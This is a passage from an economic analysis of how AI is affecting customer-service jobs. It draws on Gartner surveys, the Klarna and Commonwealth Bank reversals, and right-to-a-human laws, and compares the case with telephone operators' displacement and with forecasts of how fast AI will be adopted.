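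Customer service is also an unusual product because callers seldom pay for it, so lower costs don't directly lead them to call more. People contact an airline when a flight is cancelled, for example, and a fall in the airline's costs doesn't cause more cancellations. But a company can offer more help, such as by answering at night or shortening its queues. Shorter queues may encourage people to call about small problems they would have ignored, much as phone menus probably encouraged bank customers to check their balances more often.

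However, AI would handle much of this extra demand. A company that offers help at night because AI makes it cheap will probably use AI to provide it.

Employment figures so far do not support the argument that cheaper service creates more work for agents than AI removes, since the number of agents fell both in the United States and worldwide. Cheaper service may still have prevented a larger fall, but nobody can measure the extra demand without a count of customer contacts.

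A different version of the argument fits the Philippine growth better. AI can make agents abroad easier for American customers to understand, so companies may send them more work. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. The same article cites research on eBay, whose exports rose 17.5 per cent after it introduced automatic translation. That study concerned sales of goods, so the improvement in the English of agents who used the assistant is more direct evidence. If this version is right, Manila would gain agents, but the total number of agents need not rise, and some of the new jobs would replace jobs in richer countries.

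Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at Cornell University, told Fortune that the industry may also have survived because the technology is not yet good enough to replace agents. If he is right, improvements in the technology would put those jobs at risk.

Price could also protect agents in cheaper countries. In January 2026 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2030 resolving a customer's problem with generative AI would cost more than using an offshore human agent. Ten months earlier it had predicted that AI would resolve 80 per cent of common customer service issues without human help by 2029. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) lists both forecasts in its references. Both could come true, but companies would then be using AI for most common problems in 2029 even though offshore agents would be cheaper by 2030. Gartner has probably misjudged either the price of AI or how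 companies will respond to it.

### How the pace compares with the operators' record

The number of American telephone operators kept rising for about 50 years after AT&T installed its first dial telephones. Customer service employment also took about half a century to begin a clear decline after companies started automating simple enquiries with the first phone menus in the 1970s. The number of customer service representatives fell by a tenth within three years of ChatGPT's release, but counting only from that release makes AI look much faster than dial telephones because it leaves out the earlier automation.

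The rate of decline since then has not been unusual. The number of customer service representatives fell by 3.6 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025, close to the 3.3 per cent a year for telephone operators between 1972 and 1982. Unionised operators lost jobs more than twice as fast between 1984 and 2000.

In a single city, however, a cutover removed most of the operator jobs held by young women within two years. Nobody has found an equally abrupt loss across a whole city or group of employers in the AI data, but the studies are not well designed to find one. They average over thousands of workplaces, so a few that had replaced nearly all their agents would barely change the result. National counts of operators hid the cutovers in the same way. To find such a loss, a researcher would need to know when each company handed its calls over to AI.

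#### Where the workers went

As with telephone operators, companies have recruited fewer beginners while the number of older workers has held steady or grown. Young women who might have become operators found other work about as often as before. Something similar may be happening today, since total employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the Stanford dashboard's sample has changed only modestly since 2022. But the dashboard counts jobs at companies and doesn't follow people, so it misses anyone who never found a first job.

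People who left call centres often did no better than the operators who had to change occupation. Revelio Labs found that half of former call-centre workers in middle-income countries took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 per cent moved into technical support, software and data, or jobs helping business clients get more from a product, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher.

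These figures include people who left by choice, and there is no comparison group of workers whose employers had not adopted AI. Some people have always left call centres for worse-paid jobs, so the effect of AI could be smaller than it appears. The figures also cover only people who found another job. Among operators over 25, the main danger was leaving work altogether, and a study of people who changed jobs leaves out anyone who did so.

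Secretarial jobs absorbed many would-be operators, but they may absorb fewer workers this time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* now includes secretaries and administrative assistants. It also projects 156,000 fewer general office clerks by 2035, compared with 142,000 fewer customer service representatives.

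## Customer backlash and reversed job cuts in surveys and case reports

Employers that have stopped recruiting young agents can start again if customers reject automated service. The claim that poor quality forces firms to bring people back depends on such a backlash, and its supporters cite a handful of companies that cut staff because of AI and then reversed the cuts. Phone menus provide a much longer record of customer reactions, because callers have complained about them for decades.

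### Callers disliked phone menus, but companies kept them

Dean (2008), in *What's wrong with IVR self-service*, questioned roughly equal numbers of men and women in three age groups and found that they strongly preferred a human operator to an automated phone menu. They thought menus took longer and handled their particular needs less well, and that companies had installed the menus for their own benefit. Frustrated callers also thought less of the company as a whole. But callers' satisfaction depended mainly on how quickly they finished, so a company could please many of them with a faster menu and no extra staff.

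The Conversation's *Customer service on hold* describes an American survey of 1,321 people, chosen to match the national population, with 50 follow-up interviews. Ninety per cent wanted a live agent at the start, and 83 per cent had reached one by the end. Only 10 per cent were satisfied with the phone menu and 3 per cent liked using it. Three-quarters complained about having to listen to irrelevant options.

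In the survey, 83 per cent ended up with a person, while menus at many banks completed about 80 per cent of calls. The figures probably differ because the survey asked about getting help with a product or service, and someone who checks a bank balance in a minute may not think of that as customer service. Interactions, which sponsored the survey, also had an interest in showing how much people hated traditional menus, because it sells competing speech systems.

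Many interviewees had opened a live chat with the company while stuck in its phone menu or on hold. If they then hung up, the company might have recorded the call as contained (handled without an agent), even though an agent was answering the same question by chat.

Other callers looked for ways around the menus. In 2005 the American software entrepreneur Paul English published a list of the keys to press to reach a person at various companies. The list grew into the website GetHuman. In 2018 the mobile operator T-Mobile US took the unusual step of promising customers a dedicated team that would answer without a phone menu. By 2024 the company was developing an AI customer service system with OpenAI.

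Most companies kept their phone menus. Half of the respondents in the American survey had begun their most recent customer service experience with one, almost 20 years after an earlier study had also found that customers preferred human beings. One reason may be that customers could rarely punish a company for its menu. People choose an airline, for example, by its fares and flight times, often months before they need to call it, and its competitors probably have menus too.

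Neither survey tracked whether customers took their business elsewhere, so both are good evidence that customers disliked the automation but weak evidence that companies lost sales. Complaints may still have persuaded companies to keep letting customers reach a human agent. That preserves some jobs, but far fewer than having agents answer every call.

Customers' views of AI are more mixed. *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* (Davison, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 3,566 customers, half of whom said that contacting a company was easier when it used generative AI. Yet 87 per cent thought it essential that the company also let them reach a human agent, so many evidently held both opinions. The number of agents a company needs depends on how many customers use that option, rather than how many want it to be available.

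### How many companies have cut agents because of AI?

In July and August 2026 Gartner surveyed 275 people who run customer service departments, and it published the results on job cuts on 5 November. Twenty-one per cent said their organisations had reduced the number of human agents because of AI. Those organisations had cut an average of 16.7 per cent of the workforce over the previous 18 months, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI's effect on customer service headcount*. If the others cut nobody because of AI, the average reduction across all the organisations was:

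0.21 × 16.7 = 3.5 per cent

The cuts that managers attribute to AI come to about 2.3 per cent a year. The number of American customer service representatives fell faster, by 3.6 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025, but the cuts are not trivial beside that decline. The comparison is loose, because the periods differ and the survey was not a census of American employers.

The 3.5 per cent figure also counts a company with 20 agents the same as one with 20,000. If the organisations that made cuts employed half the agents in the sample, and each cut 16.7 per cent of its agents, the total number of agents would have fallen by about 8 per cent. If they employed only 5 per cent of the agents, the total would have fallen by less than 1 per cent.

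Gartner had asked a similar question in October 2025, when 20 per cent of 321 leaders said they had reduced agent staffing because of AI. Gartner (2025) also found that 55 per cent had kept staffing stable while handling more customers. The samples are too small to show whether the share reducing staff held steady between the two surveys. It rose from 20 to 21 per cent, but even if both samples had been random, the true change could have been anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 7.

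#### Hiring freezes and layoffs

Only 20 per cent of the leaders in the 2026 survey said they were using forced job cuts, while 45 per cent reported a hiring freeze and 39 per cent were moving agents to other parts of the business. Emily Potosky, a Gartner analyst, said these indirect methods would take time to produce results.

A complete hiring freeze would shrink a department by about 28 per cent in 18 months at the 20 per cent annual turnover that Holman and colleagues found. That is much more than the average cut in Gartner's survey, so many of the freezes must be recent or partial, or the managers did not count the resulting losses as cuts caused by AI. If the freezes continue, agent numbers could fall a good deal further with few layoffs.

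Managers' plans also point to more cuts. Gartner (2026) reported in April that 31 per cent of 321 leaders had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to do so by the end of March 2027. That figure combines layoffs already made with plans that might never be carried out. In the same survey, 85 per cent of leaders were giving their agents wider responsibilities.

#### Poor returns have not led to much rehiring

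*AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4 per cent of the companies in Gartner's survey of 275 leaders had achieved the return they expected from AI. Yet just 7 per cent had rehired people after earlier job cuts, and 11 per cent planned to do so within 18 months.

Most of the disappointed companies had made no AI-related job cuts, so the number that rehired is better compared with the 21 per cent that had. If all the rehiring took place among those companies, a third of them had rehired someone, which is a substantial share. Some of the rehiring may, however, have followed cuts made for other reasons.

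Rehiring may have restored few of the lost jobs. If a third of the companies that made cuts refilled a fifth of the jobs they had removed, the average reduction across Gartner's sample would go from 3.5 per cent to 3.3 per cent. If those companies refilled every job, it would still be 2.3 per cent. The survey is evidence that reversals occur, but Gartner did not report how many people the companies had rehired, so we can't tell how much of the job loss was undone.

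### What Klarna reversed

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the most widely cited example of a company that replaced people with AI and regretted it. In February 2024 it said its chatbot was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents (Fortune, 2024). The 700 figure was an estimate of the work done, not the number of people Klarna had dismissed.

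In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much emphasis on cost and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna was recruiting again so that customers could always speak to a person. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reported that the company had started with two freelance agents in a pilot scheme, who could work from anywhere in Sweden and choose their own hours. Their pay started at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour.

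The scheme also wasn't designed to give former agents their jobs back. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna already used "the few thousand human agents" employed by its contractors, and that Siemiatkowski hoped eventually to replace them with freelancers. A successful pilot might therefore have moved work from the contractors' agents to freelancers without creating any new work.

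If the two-thirds of chats handled by Klarna's chatbot were equivalent to the work of 700 agents, the remaining third would need only 350, assuming each chat took as long. Klarna still had a few thousand contract agents. The figures are from different years, but the gap is so large that the chatbot must have been taking the shortest enquiries, or much of the agents' work must have come by telephone or other routes.

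Klarna went on expanding its use of AI. It told Ivanova that it was "very much still AI-first" and that it still would not replace employees who left, apart from the freelance agents. When it reported its third-quarter results in 2025, Klarna estimated that the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million (CX Dive, 2025), though the company had good reason to impress investors.

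Klarna's total workforce fell from about 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025, mainly because it stopped replacing people who left, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay*. Klarna as a whole therefore did not return to its old size. But these figures cover every department and exclude the contractors' agents, so they don't show how many customer service jobs disappeared.

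### How Commonwealth Bank got its numbers wrong

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia's job cut was much smaller, but the bank reversed it much more completely. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because a voice bot was answering customers' calls. The union disputed those 45 cuts before Australia's Fair Work Commission, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*.

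In August the bank admitted that the 45 jobs were not redundant and apologised. Information Age reported that the employees could stay in their jobs, move to another position at the bank or still take redundancy. The bank had about 2,400 contact-centre staff, so the reversal affected fewer than 2 per cent of them. The bank did not reverse the other 45 planned cuts.

The bank had said the bot reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The union replied that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone.

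Even the bank's own figure does not seem to justify 45 redundancies. Suppose that each call takes six minutes and that an agent spends 1,250 hours a year on calls, or about 24 a week:

- 2,000 calls × 6 minutes = 200 hours a week
- 200 hours / 24 hours per agent = about 8 agents

To free 45 agents, the 2,000 calls would have had to last more than half an hour each. The bot may also have shortened some of the calls it passed on, since its job was to sort callers before they reached an agent. But shortening those calls would have had to save far more time than removing the others did.

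There is little sign that customers forced the bank to reverse its decision. Its employees knew how busy they were and had a union that could take the dispute to a tribunal. Agents without a union might have noticed the same mistake but been unable to correct it. The bank kept the bot, and in the same month it announced a partnership with OpenAI that included work on customer service.

### Other reversals, and cuts that continued

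An Associated Press report from October 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts* (Bussewitz, 2026), adds an example from the car industry. Ford said in June that it had hired or promoted 350 experienced engineers after AI tools for quality control performed worse than expected. Some of these engineers already worked at Ford, and the company continued to use AI. This is evidence that managers can overestimate the technology, but it doesn't involve customer service or customer backlash.

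The software company Salesforce made a far larger cut than any of these companies reversed. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in August 2025 that it had cut its customer support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000, and he credited AI agents with handling millions of conversations, according to CX Dive. This is a fall of 44 per cent. Salesforce sells AI agents, so Benioff had a commercial reason to credit them. His totals do not separate people who left from those who moved to other jobs, or show whether the company has since needed more staff.

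The broadcaster Sky cut 2,000 contact-centre jobs in 2025 in an AI-based reorganisation, according to CXM's *Most Service Leaders Are Expanding Agent Responsibilities, Not Cutting Jobs, Gartner Finds*. That is more than 40 times the number of jobs Commonwealth Bank restored.

AT&T's replacement of operators with speech recognition in the 1990s, which went ahead despite the union's campaign, is still the best example of a job cut that lasted many years.

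### Why reversals can seem more common than they are

Some headlines have presented forecasts as things that had already happened. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that half of organisations would abandon their plans to reduce their customer service workforce because of AI. ITPro reported this with the headline that half of enterprises "are now backtracking". A company that abandons such a plan may not have dismissed anyone, so it may have nobody to rehire.

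Some press coverage also overstated Klarna's reversal. IBTimes UK's *Klarna Slashed 40% of its Staff for AI* described the company as "scrambling to rehire humans" after a customer backlash. Siemiatkowski had admitted that quality had fallen, but Klarna had recruited only two freelancers at that point. Information Age wrote that Klarna had "rehired" some of its customer service staff, but the scheme was open to new people, and Siemiatkowski suggested that some recruits could be enthusiastic Klarna customers.

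Articles about reversed job cuts also cite the same few companies repeatedly, so a reader who sees Klarna in five of them may remember its one reversal as five. A company that cuts 500 jobs and never refills them usually makes the news once, if at all.

Some reversals must also go unnoticed. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a company that makes employment tests, told Bussewitz that firms may refill jobs quietly because they don't want to admit a mistake to shareholders. They can also send the work to a contractor or advertise the job under a new title. Nobody has a reliable count of the reversals or the cuts that lasted.

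#### Surveys of regret

Published estimates of rehiring range from 7 to 50 per cent, largely because they measure different things. The table includes figures from TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026), which summarises several surveys and forecasts.

| Source | What the figure refers to | Figure |
|---|---|---:|
| Gartner survey, summer 2026 | Service leaders whose organisations had rehired after earlier reductions | 7% |
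| Robert Half survey, reported June 2026 | Companies that had rehired for jobs they had eliminated | about 29% |
| Gartner forecast, October 2026 | Employees replaced by AI whom employers will rehire by 2029 | 30% |
| Forrester forecast, late 2025 | Layoffs attributed to AI that employers will quietly reverse | about 50% |
| Gartner forecast, February 2026 | Companies attributing cuts to AI that will hire people for similar work by 2027 | 50% |

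Three of the five figures are forecasts. The figures also differ in what they measure, since some count companies and others count workers. If a company dismisses 500 agents and rehires five, a survey of companies would count that as a reversal, but only 1 per cent of the workers have their jobs back.

The sources also disagree on what rehiring means. In its February forecast, Gartner (2026) counts people hired to do similar work under a different job title. TechSpot describes Robert Half's figure as covering exactly the same roles, while Bussewitz writes that the firm's respondents had hired people for "the same or similar work". Under the looser definition, a company that replaced 50 agents with one person who checks a chatbot's answers might say it had rehired.

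Robert Half surveyed 2,000 hiring managers. Companies that have stopped recruiting need fewer of them, so the survey may miss many of the companies whose cuts lasted. Robert Half also makes its money by finding staff for employers. Customer support had a lower rehiring rate than finance, human resources or technology, so even the 29 per cent probably overstates rehiring in call centres.

Gartner's respondents have a different bias. People who run service departments may be reluctant to report that a machine could do most of their staff's work, and managers whose departments have closed will not be in the sample. Like the companies that sell AI, Gartner also has something to gain from its survey, because it sells advice to these managers and so has a reason to tell them that staffing decisions are difficult. None of this proves that the answers are wrong.

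It is also hard to tell which layoffs AI caused. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, said in February 2026 that wider economic conditions had influenced most of the recent job cuts. If a company blames AI for cuts it made because sales were falling, then hires again when sales recover, the rehiring may look like a failure of AI.

Gartner attributed less than 1 per cent of 2025 layoffs to productivity gains from AI, according to LeMagIT's *30 % des salariés remplacés par l'IA devront être réembauchés, selon Gartner* (2026). Gartner's forecast that employers will rehire 30 per cent of the workers replaced by AI may therefore concern a small group. If it applied to that group, employers would rehire fewer than 3 in every 1,000 people laid off that year. The forecast also implies that 70 per cent of the workers replaced by AI would not get their jobs back.

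### Rules that give customers a right to a person

When complaints fail, customers may be able to change a company's behaviour through the law. Courts and tribunals can make a company pay for a chatbot's mistakes, but the sums may be too small to affect staffing. Air Canada had to pay a customer $880 after its chatbot invented a refund policy, according to Ivanova. A legal right to speak to a person could have a larger effect, because it would apply to every customer, not only those who suffer a loss.

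Spain has one of the broadest rules. Its Law 10/2025, passed in December 2025, bars large companies and suppliers of basic services such as electricity, water and telecommunications from making an automated system the only way to get help. It also sets a target of answering calls within three minutes, so companies cannot comply by leaving callers on hold indefinitely. The law gave companies until late December 2026 to adapt, so it is too early to judge its effect on employment.

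The European Union has a narrower rule for financial services sold at a distance. Under Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since June 2026, customers dealing with a chatbot or similar online tool can ask for a person before they sign a contract, and in some cases afterwards. In the United States, the FCC's proposed rules and the House version of the Keep Call Centers in America Act would let callers ask for an American agent, but neither is in force.

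How many jobs a right to speak to a person protects depends on how many customers use it. Suppose AI could complete 80 of every 100 contacts, leaving 20 for agents. If a quarter of the customers whom AI could have helped ask for a person instead, agents handle 40 contacts, and the company needs twice as many agents. If only one in 20 asks, agents handle 24, and the company needs a fifth more. Some of those agents may work abroad, because the Spanish and European rules don't require them to be in the same country as the customer.

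## Whether the earlier pace should carry over to AI

Customers' complaints and legal rights may keep some agents on the phones, but the broader case for expecting slow displacement comes from history. Rinehart (2024), in *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*, starts from the switchboard. He argues that telephone companies took about a century to replace operators because so much of the business depended on them, and that AI will take time for the same reason. He finds similar delays in factories, where electric power gained real momentum only after about 1914, and on farms, where the tractor, an invention of the 1890s, spread in the 1920s and 1930s. Set out in steps, the argument is:

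1. Earlier service automation took decades.
2. It took that long because tasks depended on one another, each site had to pay large fixed costs, and the early machines were immature.
3. The same causes hold AI back.
4. AI will therefore displace service workers slowly.

### A slow national change with fast local ones

Dial service took decades to spread across the United States, but Rinehart makes the change look later than it was. He writes that it began in earnest in the 1960s and 1970s, although 60 per cent of Bell telephones had dials by 1940. He ends his account in 1991, when a farming town near Fresno, California, gave up the country's last hand-operated switchboard. That date is a poor guide to how long a typical operator kept her job, because a city could lose most of its operators' work overnight.

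The switch to dial telephones took decades, but later changes went faster. AT&T replaced thousands of long-distance operators within three years, and India had a large offshore industry only a few years after the first multinationals tried moving customer care there. Offshoring didn't replace workers with machines, but it is evidence of how quickly a company can hand over its calls. These cases make it doubtful that service automation generally takes decades.

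### Why AT&T moved faster the second time

AT&T took 59 years to introduce dial service but planned to install speech recognition nationwide in two years, because it no longer had to change everything around the operator. The difference suggests that making those changes caused most of the original delay.

This is only one comparison, and AT&T had also lost its monopoly by then, which may have made it more eager to cut costs. But the comparison fits Feigenbaum and Gross's explanation for the slow start.

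If the obstacles determined how many years AT&T needed, a forecast for AI should be based on how many of the same obstacles AI faces, not on that number of years.

### How far the same obstacles hold AI back

AT&T had to pay for new equipment at every exchange. A software company can develop an AI system once and sell it to thousands of call centres, which run it on the telephone lines and computers they already have. Small companies can rent the same system as large ones, so they may not wait as long as small towns did for dial telephones.

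Some costs still recur with each company that adopts AI. A call centre has to connect the AI to its records, decide which refunds the AI may approve, and test the results. OpenAI has sent its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere do this kind of work. Suppose the work costs $200,000 and AI saves $2 a call. The company recovers its money after 100,000 calls, which takes about five weeks at a million calls a year and two years at 50,000. The larger company still has the advantage, but the smaller one doesn't have to wait decades.

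The links between tasks are a harder problem. Feigenbaum and Gross borrow a distinction from Agrawal and colleagues between "point solutions", which fit into existing work, and "system solutions", which require a company to redesign it. Software that spots fraudulent card payments is a point solution. Sending out goods before customers order them would be a system solution, because an online shop would have to redesign almost everything it does. It can be hard to tell in advance which kind a machine will be. Shops that adopted barcode scanners also needed stock-control software, staff training, and suppliers willing to print the codes, even though a scanner seems to replace only the work of a cashier.

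Customer service includes both kinds. An assistant that suggests replies fits into an agent's existing work, and an AI system that tells callers where their parcel is only has to read a record. A system that cancels a contract or settles a disputed bill also needs access to payments and fraud checks, and the company is liable for its mistakes. Companies will probably automate the two kinds of call at very different speeds.

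AI does have one advantage that follows from Feigenbaum and Gross's own model. They assume that a company buys a separate machine for each task, at a price θ. A business with n activities and one shared task then pays:

cost of automating everything = (1 + n) × θ

With five activities, that means six machines. A single AI system that could do all six tasks might cost little more than one of those machines. The company could also skip the stage in which a machine does one task and people do the rest, which made waiting worthwhile in the model. AI can handle unscripted requests, so its breadth is as good a reason as its price to expect it to spread faster than dial switching.

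As for immature technology, AT&T tested automatic switches for more than a decade before recommending them, and exchanges then kept the equipment they had bought. AI developers release better models every few months, and a call centre can often adopt one without replacing anything else.

Unreliability could still delay the automation of harder calls. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, was signed by people who disagree about whether AI will change the world quickly. They agreed that AI might still fail at booking a flight through an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They noted that a human travel agent may choose an inconvenient flight to Paris but won't book one to London by accident. If AI handled a million calls a year for a company and made a serious mistake in one of every 1,000, the company would have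 1,000 serious mistakes to put right. It might accept that error rate for parcel enquiries but not for mortgage payments. Some signatories have since come to expect much faster progress.

### The case that adoption will be slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, and compare it to electricity and the internet. They argue that inventing new AI methods, developing products, and adopting those products each have their own timescale.

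Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say they would expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities advanced rapidly. They argue that laws, liability, people's habits and the way organisations work limit the pace, and a more capable model does not remove any of these limits. A laboratory breakthrough is therefore not evidence against their argument.

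*AI as Normal Technology* also warns against confusing a product's release with its use. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. According to Narayanan's slides of the same title, 40 per cent of US adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

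These figures cover people who decide for themselves whether to use a tool, but in a call centre one manager can decide for every caller. A customer who has never opened a chatbot will talk to one if the bank puts it on the telephone line. So low use by individuals is weak evidence that companies will be slow to automate their calls.

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on safety also comes from medicine, where malpractice law, professional codes and device regulation discourage careless use. Call-centre agents need no licence for most of their work, and few of their mistakes injure anyone. Narayanan acknowledges in his slides that the internet "decimated" some professions while helping people in most others. If AI does the same, its effects could be gradual across the economy but severe for call-centre agents.

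### The case that ability will arrive suddenly

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI takes over the research that improves AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect this to begin in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow it down. They think that by then a company would probably rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

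Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the increase. Several simple projections of recent trends then suggest that an AI will outperform the best human researchers between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

If the group is right, AI could remove many of the obstacles to its own adoption. Adoption is slow when people have to connect an AI to a company's records, test its answers and rewrite the procedures. An AI that outperforms experts at virtually every office task could do this work itself.

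AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* adds that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital that wants software to predict sepsis, for example, needs meetings, a contract and training sessions, but its doctors can ask ChatGPT about a treatment plan without waiting for these. Something similar may happen in call centres, where a contractor that automates early can offer lower prices, and its competitors then have to automate too or lose their clients.

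The group has forecast what AI will be able to do, but not how many customer service agents will lose their jobs. The most important users of AI in its scenario are AI companies, governments and the armed forces. Its dates have also changed a lot. Between April and November 2025, Eli Lifland moved his middle estimate for AI that can do virtually everything people can from 2031 to 2035. A year later, he and his colleagues thought that AI able to automate all white-collar work might well arrive before 2028. In between, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in their scenario, and they later raised that figure to about 75 per cent.

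It was right to revise the forecasts when the evidence changed. But METR would not have been surprised if the true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and any forecast that relies on its estimate is subject to the same uncertainty.

#### Where the disagreement matters for call centres

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. In the joint statement, they agreed that AI would spread gradually until it could do virtually everything people can, and that it would not be normal at all if AI that capable arrived within ten years. Narayanan (2026) still argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. But he accepts that his framework might stop applying if AI began to improve itself, and he and Kapoor have written that they are more likely to be wrong in that case.

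Customer service doesn't require AI that advanced. An AI can explain a bill without outperforming the best accountants, so many agents could lose their work during the period that both sides call normal. When they lose it depends less on when AI overtakes the best researchers than on how soon employers trust it with refunds and account changes. The date when AI overtakes researchers matters much more to agents' chances of finding other work, because an AI that can do any office job could compete with them for the next one.

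### Can new tasks replace the old ones?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose theory of reinstatement fits the young women's experience, think of production as a list of tasks. People do some, and capital, including machines and software, does the rest. Automation moves a task from people to capital, which reduces the demand for labour. That demand can recover if lower costs increase sales, creating more work in the tasks people still do, or if employers invent new tasks that people do better than machines.

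Suppose that 100 tasks each employ one person and that machines take over 20 of them. If sales then grow by 10 per cent, the other 80 tasks employ 88 people. Employers need 12 new tasks to restore the lost jobs, provided that machines cannot do the new tasks as well. If machines can do some of them, the number rises:

new tasks needed = 12 / (1 − share of new tasks that machines can do)

| Share of new tasks that machines can do | New tasks needed |
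|---:|---:|
| 0% | 12 |
| 50% | 24 |
| 80% | 60 |
| 100% | No number is enough |

The share was close to zero for dial telephones. A machine that connected calls could not take dictation or serve lunch, so it did not threaten the jobs that young women moved into. AI can answer customers, but it can also write letters and keep records. In the joint statement, both sides expect displaced workers to be able to switch tasks at first, but agree that an AI able to match people at everything, the case in the bottom row of the table, would also be better than people at moving to new work.

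The census results suggest roughly where displaced workers might go if office work stops absorbing them. After a cutover, secretarial work's share of jobs rose by about a third as much as operators' share fell, and restaurant work's share rose by about half as much. Official projections now show the number of secretaries and office clerks falling, but software cannot do the physical parts of restaurant work. Former agents might therefore find jobs in restaurants, shops and care homes but earn less. That outcome would support the claim that total employment holds up but contradict the claim that displaced workers find comparable work.

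Reinstatement could also fail more completely. Young women's employment did fall in cities where the Depression was worst, because employers had little reason to find new uses for these women's labour. If AI reduced several kinds of office work at once, a city with many office jobs might be in a similar position. The theory does not rule this out, since it explains why employers would create new tasks but not how soon.

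Narayanan is more optimistic. He expects most future work to consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does so, and points out that the industrial revolution changed the meaning of work just as thoroughly. Call centres already need some people to review automated answers and take difficult cases. But if one reviewer can oversee AI that does the work of ten agents, the other nine need jobs elsewhere.

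He also uses radiology to warn against predicting that a job will disappear because AI can do its main task. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but official forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* similarly suggests that AI may take over many tasks without taking over the jobs. Radiology offers less reassurance about agents who spend the day answering simple questions, because they have fewer other tasks.

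### How Feigenbaum and Gross compare dial switching with AI

Feigenbaum and Gross accept that AI could affect a much larger share of jobs than dial telephones did. But they treat the displacement of telephone operators as a severe test of whether an economy can adjust, and they give three reasons why dial switching may have been harsher than AI.

One difference is that a mechanical switch could only replace labour, whereas AI, robots and software can also help people work. This is a reason to expect fewer job losses from AI in general. It applies to the assistant that suggested replies to agents, but not to a system that answers customers without an agent, which replaces labour as directly as a switch did.

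They also thought in 2024 that few specific uses of today's technologies would affect as many people as the loss of operators' jobs did. Smaller losses are easier for other employers to absorb. But they had compared the share of women exposed to dial telephones with the share of workers who are now cashiers or customer service staff, so automated customer service could be one of the few exceptions. Many smaller losses could also be just as hard to absorb if they came at once.

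Their remaining reason is that local telephone operators lost their work more abruptly than people in most threatened occupations are likely to. A slower change would let employers rely on attrition and give workers time to retrain. However, telephone companies set a date for each cutover and planned it two to three years ahead. A call-centre agent may keep her job for longer but have no date to prepare for, and a contractor's staff could lose their work as soon as a large client changes its system.

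These reasons support some optimism about the average worker, especially a young one, but less about workers already in the jobs being automated, as the older operators' experience suggests.

### Three cases from one industry

Even if we understood operators, phone menus and offshoring perfectly, three cases would be a small basis for a forecast. If they and AI were all random examples of the same kind of event, AI would have a one in four chance of being the fastest of the four and the same chance of being the slowest. There would therefore be a 50% chance that its speed fell outside the range of the earlier cases.

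Famous cases of automation are not a random sample, and they may exaggerate how much work machines remove. People study telephone operators because their occupation almost vanished, and Feigenbaum and Gross describe the sudden loss of a major occupation as rare. Automation that failed, or that removed a tenth of a job and then stopped, attracts fewer historians. But the switchboard also appeals to writers who want an example of slow change, because few machines took longer to reach their last customer.

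The three changes also built on one another. Phone menus needed telephones that customers could dial themselves, and speech recognition at AT&T replaced operators who remained after dial service. Call centres abroad used call-distribution equipment that companies already had at home. AI can use all of this, along with the scripts and customer records that call centres have built up, so an average of the three changes' speeds would probably underestimate how fast AI can spread.

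Technologies have spread at a wider range of speeds in other industries. Vaccines and antibiotics spread quickly in the mid-twentieth century because doctors did not have to change how they worked. Air traffic controllers in the United States still use technology from that period, despite the obvious drawbacks. Customer service partly resembles both cases, because automating answers to simple questions requires little reorganisation, while automating account changes can require a lot.

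The table compares the features that seem to have mattered most. The entries for AI describe customer service in late 2026.

| Feature | Dial switching | Phone menus and speech recognition | Offshoring | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | High at every exchange, with new switches, telephones and directories | High for each company's own design, but easy for AT&T to spread over many similar calls | Moderate, mainly for offices, managers and training | Low to begin, higher for access to records and accounts |
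| Breadth of tasks | Connecting calls, at first only local ones | Short, predictable requests | Most work that an agent can do by telephone | Unscripted requests, as well as much other office work |
| Speed of improvement | Decades | Years | Gradual, as staff gained experience and lines became cheaper | Months |
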